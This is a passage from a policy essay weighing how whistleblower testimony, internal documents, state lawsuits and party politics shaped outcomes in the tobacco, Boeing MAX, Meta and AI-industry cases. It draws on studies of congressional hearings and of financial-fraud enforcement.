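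The other half of the explanation, that testimony influences what a law says, is hard to test. In a 2012 survey of 862 state legislators, only 6 percent said testimony changed their votes, according to WashU's *Legislative decision-making can be influenced by testimony* (2015). Most said it made them more aware of an issue or led them to act, for example by doing more research. Legislators may not know what changed their minds, or may not want to admit it. The results also may not apply to members of Congress, who have more staff and stronger party leaders than most state legislators.

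In *From Debate to Statute*, Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026) tried to trace how statements at a hearing influence the text of a bill. Their method compares versions of the bill from before and after the hearing and groups the edits into meaningful changes. An AI model then finds the hearing statements related to each change and rates how early each speaker raised the point, what the speaker added and how closely the statement matches the new text. They tested the method on a 2017 nuclear waste bill, where testimony appeared to influence technical provisions, mainly through how witnesses described the problem and less often through wording copied into the bill.

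That is only one bill, and the three researchers caution that the AI's ratings still need systematic validation. A match could also occur because a lobbyist gave the same idea to both the witness and the committee's staff. But someone could apply the method to drafts of the 2020 aircraft law to see whether the provisions on authorized representatives changed after the whistleblower supplied Boeing's survey.

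Tobacco is the strongest evidence against the disaster explanation. Smoking killed far more people than the MAX did, but it killed them gradually, and no single event forced Congress to act in 2009. By then the industry had already paid the states billions of dollars without any disaster. Disasters probably explain why Congress moved so quickly on Boeing, but not why cigarette makers and Meta eventually had to pay.

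### Documents and the people who supply them

The tobacco and Instagram cases had internal documents and large settlements, while the 2024 AI testimony had neither. This could suggest that an insider's main role is to provide such documents.

Zatko's case fits that view least well, because he had exhibits and the FTC had an order to enforce, yet no fine or suit appears to have followed. His case suggests that documents are of limited use unless someone with the power to act on them also wants to.

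The effect of documents is also hard to separate from the effect of insiders, who often supply the documents or explain where to find them. Research on financial fraud helps separate the two because the SEC and the Justice Department can demand a company's records whether or not an insider comes forward. If only the records mattered, cases with a whistleblower should end much like cases without one.

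In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Call, Martin and colleagues combined federal enforcement actions since 2002 with 934 complaints from employees who said their employers had punished them for reporting financial misconduct. They found that when a whistleblower was involved, companies and executives paid higher penalties, executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

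An earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), gives a rough idea of the size of the difference. It covered 1,133 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. After adjusting for the seriousness of the violation and the size of the company, it estimated that penalties against companies averaged about $77 million more in whistleblower cases. Prison sentences were almost 22 months longer, and enforcement took about 10 months longer in total. The longer enforcement need not conflict with the later finding, since a regulator with an insider's help might start earlier and then have more to investigate.

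These studies cannot show how often a tip leads to enforcement, because every case in them had already reached that stage. Insiders may also be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but a whistleblower may know things about a fraud's severity that no public measure captures. Even so, the results suggest that an insider contributes more to a case than the documents a regulator would have obtained anyway.

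Insiders also expose some frauds that nobody else has noticed, though less often than their fame suggests. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each to identify who first brought it to light. Employees exposed 17 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC only 7 percent. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24 percent.

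"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" credits only whoever exposed a fraud first. It credits the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember as the whistleblower. By the same standard, Haugen would get credit for exposing Instagram's research because she was the newspaper's source, but Pierson would get none for exposing the MAX's problems because the crashes had already done so.

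Dyck and colleagues also found that money made a large difference. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. People who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, and such fraud is more common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. The study found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections had encouraged employees to come forward, though its data ended only two years after the law passed. Among employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

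### Courts and state governments

States won the largest sums from both the tobacco companies and Meta, while federal bills stalled. A state attorney general can sue without the 60 Senate votes a federal bill usually needs, and a lawsuit can force a company to produce far more documents than an insider could take.

States have also moved first on AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) contrasts the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California gives companies 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will give them 72 hours to report safety incidents once it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

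AI insiders may have influenced California's SB 53 without going through Congress. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited the "Right to Warn" letter when it discussed whistleblower protections, three months before the governor signed the bill. The citation is a more direct link to a statute than anyone has found for the 2024 Senate testimony, though it does not show that the letter changed the bill.

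Boeing is the strongest counterexample to the idea that courts and states act when Congress won't. Congress rewrote the certification rules about a year after Pierson testified. The criminal case lasted almost five years and ended without a conviction, and no state could have changed how the FAA approves planes.

Even the tobacco case shows the limits of litigation. The states could make the companies pay and restrict some of their marketing, but only Congress could give the FDA power over cigarettes. The states also had medical costs to recover, whereas a state has none when an AI company takes a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. In that case, the state needs a law such as SB 53 that makes the company's conduct or false statements illegal whether or not they cause harm.

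### Party control and industry opposition

The tobacco case also supports a more cynical explanation, that elections and lobbyists decide what happens and evidence matters much less. Henry Waxman's investigation ended when his party lost the House. The 1998 tobacco bill failed after the companies turned against it, and the 2009 law passed when Democrats controlled Congress and the largest company supported it.

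Party control affects whom Congress hears. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You collected data on 74,082 congressional hearings held from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, and looked more closely at House hearings on legislation. When the president and the House majority belonged to different parties, the share of witnesses from federal agencies at these hearings was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from universities and think tanks was two points higher. The difference in agency witnesses appeared mainly on subjects the president had emphasized. Committees seemed to be limiting the influence of a rival administration and finding expertise elsewhere.

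The mix of witnesses also depended on the hearing's purpose. When a committee was exploring a subject without a specific bill, it invited relatively more researchers, officials and corporate witnesses. Once it had a bill to consider, it called more witnesses from labor unions, trade associations and membership groups, because they could tell members who would support or fight the bill. *Hearings on the Hill* argues that close competition for control of government gives party leaders and interest groups more opportunity to control what legislators learn.

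The Republican victory ended Waxman's investigation, and in 1995 the new House majority also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that had advised Congress on science and new technology. Two House committees had relied on it especially heavily, including the parent of Waxman's subcommittee. Ban and colleagues compared these two with other committees before and after the closure, and found that the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 percent in the two committees. They seem to have needed in-house experts to find and assess outside ones, as does a committee hearing a technical warning about AI.

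This research shows who gets invited to testify, but it does not test whether their testimony changes the law. It also cannot show how insiders fare, because it sorts witnesses into 18 types by the organization they represent, none of them for whistleblowers. Helen Toner would probably have counted as a researcher, because she worked at Georgetown.

The 2020 aircraft law is the hardest case to explain by party, since a Democratic House and a Republican Senate passed it and President Trump signed it. The Kids Online Safety Act is also hard to explain this way. It had overwhelming support from both parties in the Senate but stalled, even after Republicans took control of both chambers.

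Meta's settlement shows that industry opposition has limits as well, because the company could not lobby a jury as it could Congress. Elections and lobbying probably have the most influence over whether Congress keeps investigating and passes a bill. They have less influence over lawsuits already under way, which is why tobacco documents kept coming out after Waxman lost his chairmanship.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

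These comparisons all rest on well-known cases, some of which became well known only because of later events. If the second MAX had not crashed, Pierson's letter to Boeing's directors would probably be an unanswered complaint that nobody outside the company had heard of. Insiders who contacted a committee and never got a reply are almost entirely missing from the record.

A list of famous cases can make an irrelevant factor look important. Suppose 500 insiders bring documents to Congress and another 500 bring none, and a law follows in ten cases from each group. Documents would have made no difference. But if reporters mostly remember the successes that came with quotable memos, the list will suggest that documents are nearly essential.

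For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) chose 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, including John Barnett of Boeing. They acknowledged that the lists favored successful and famous people. Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. The rate among all whistleblowers could be higher or lower, since a dramatic dismissal can help make a case famous, while people who report anonymously may escape both punishment and attention.

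SEC figures give some idea of how many cases such lists omit. Beri and Baker point out that the agency received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. These figures don't give a success rate, because an award may be for a tip from years earlier and is available only when penalties exceed $1 million. Some of the other tips may also have helped in smaller cases or prompted a company to fix a problem quietly. But anyone who studied only the 47 recipients would learn little about the other tips.

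The fraud research covers a wider range of cases, but fraud is easier to prosecute than most of what AI whistleblowers warn about. It is already illegal, the SEC polices it, and investigators can count the money investors lost. Dyck and colleagues built their sample from shareholder lawsuits and generally kept only those that had settled for at least $3 million, so a dangerous but legal decision at a private company would not be in their data. Their findings should therefore apply fairly well to an Anthropic employee who reports a false statement in a securities filing, but much less well to a forecast like the one William Saunders gave the Senate.
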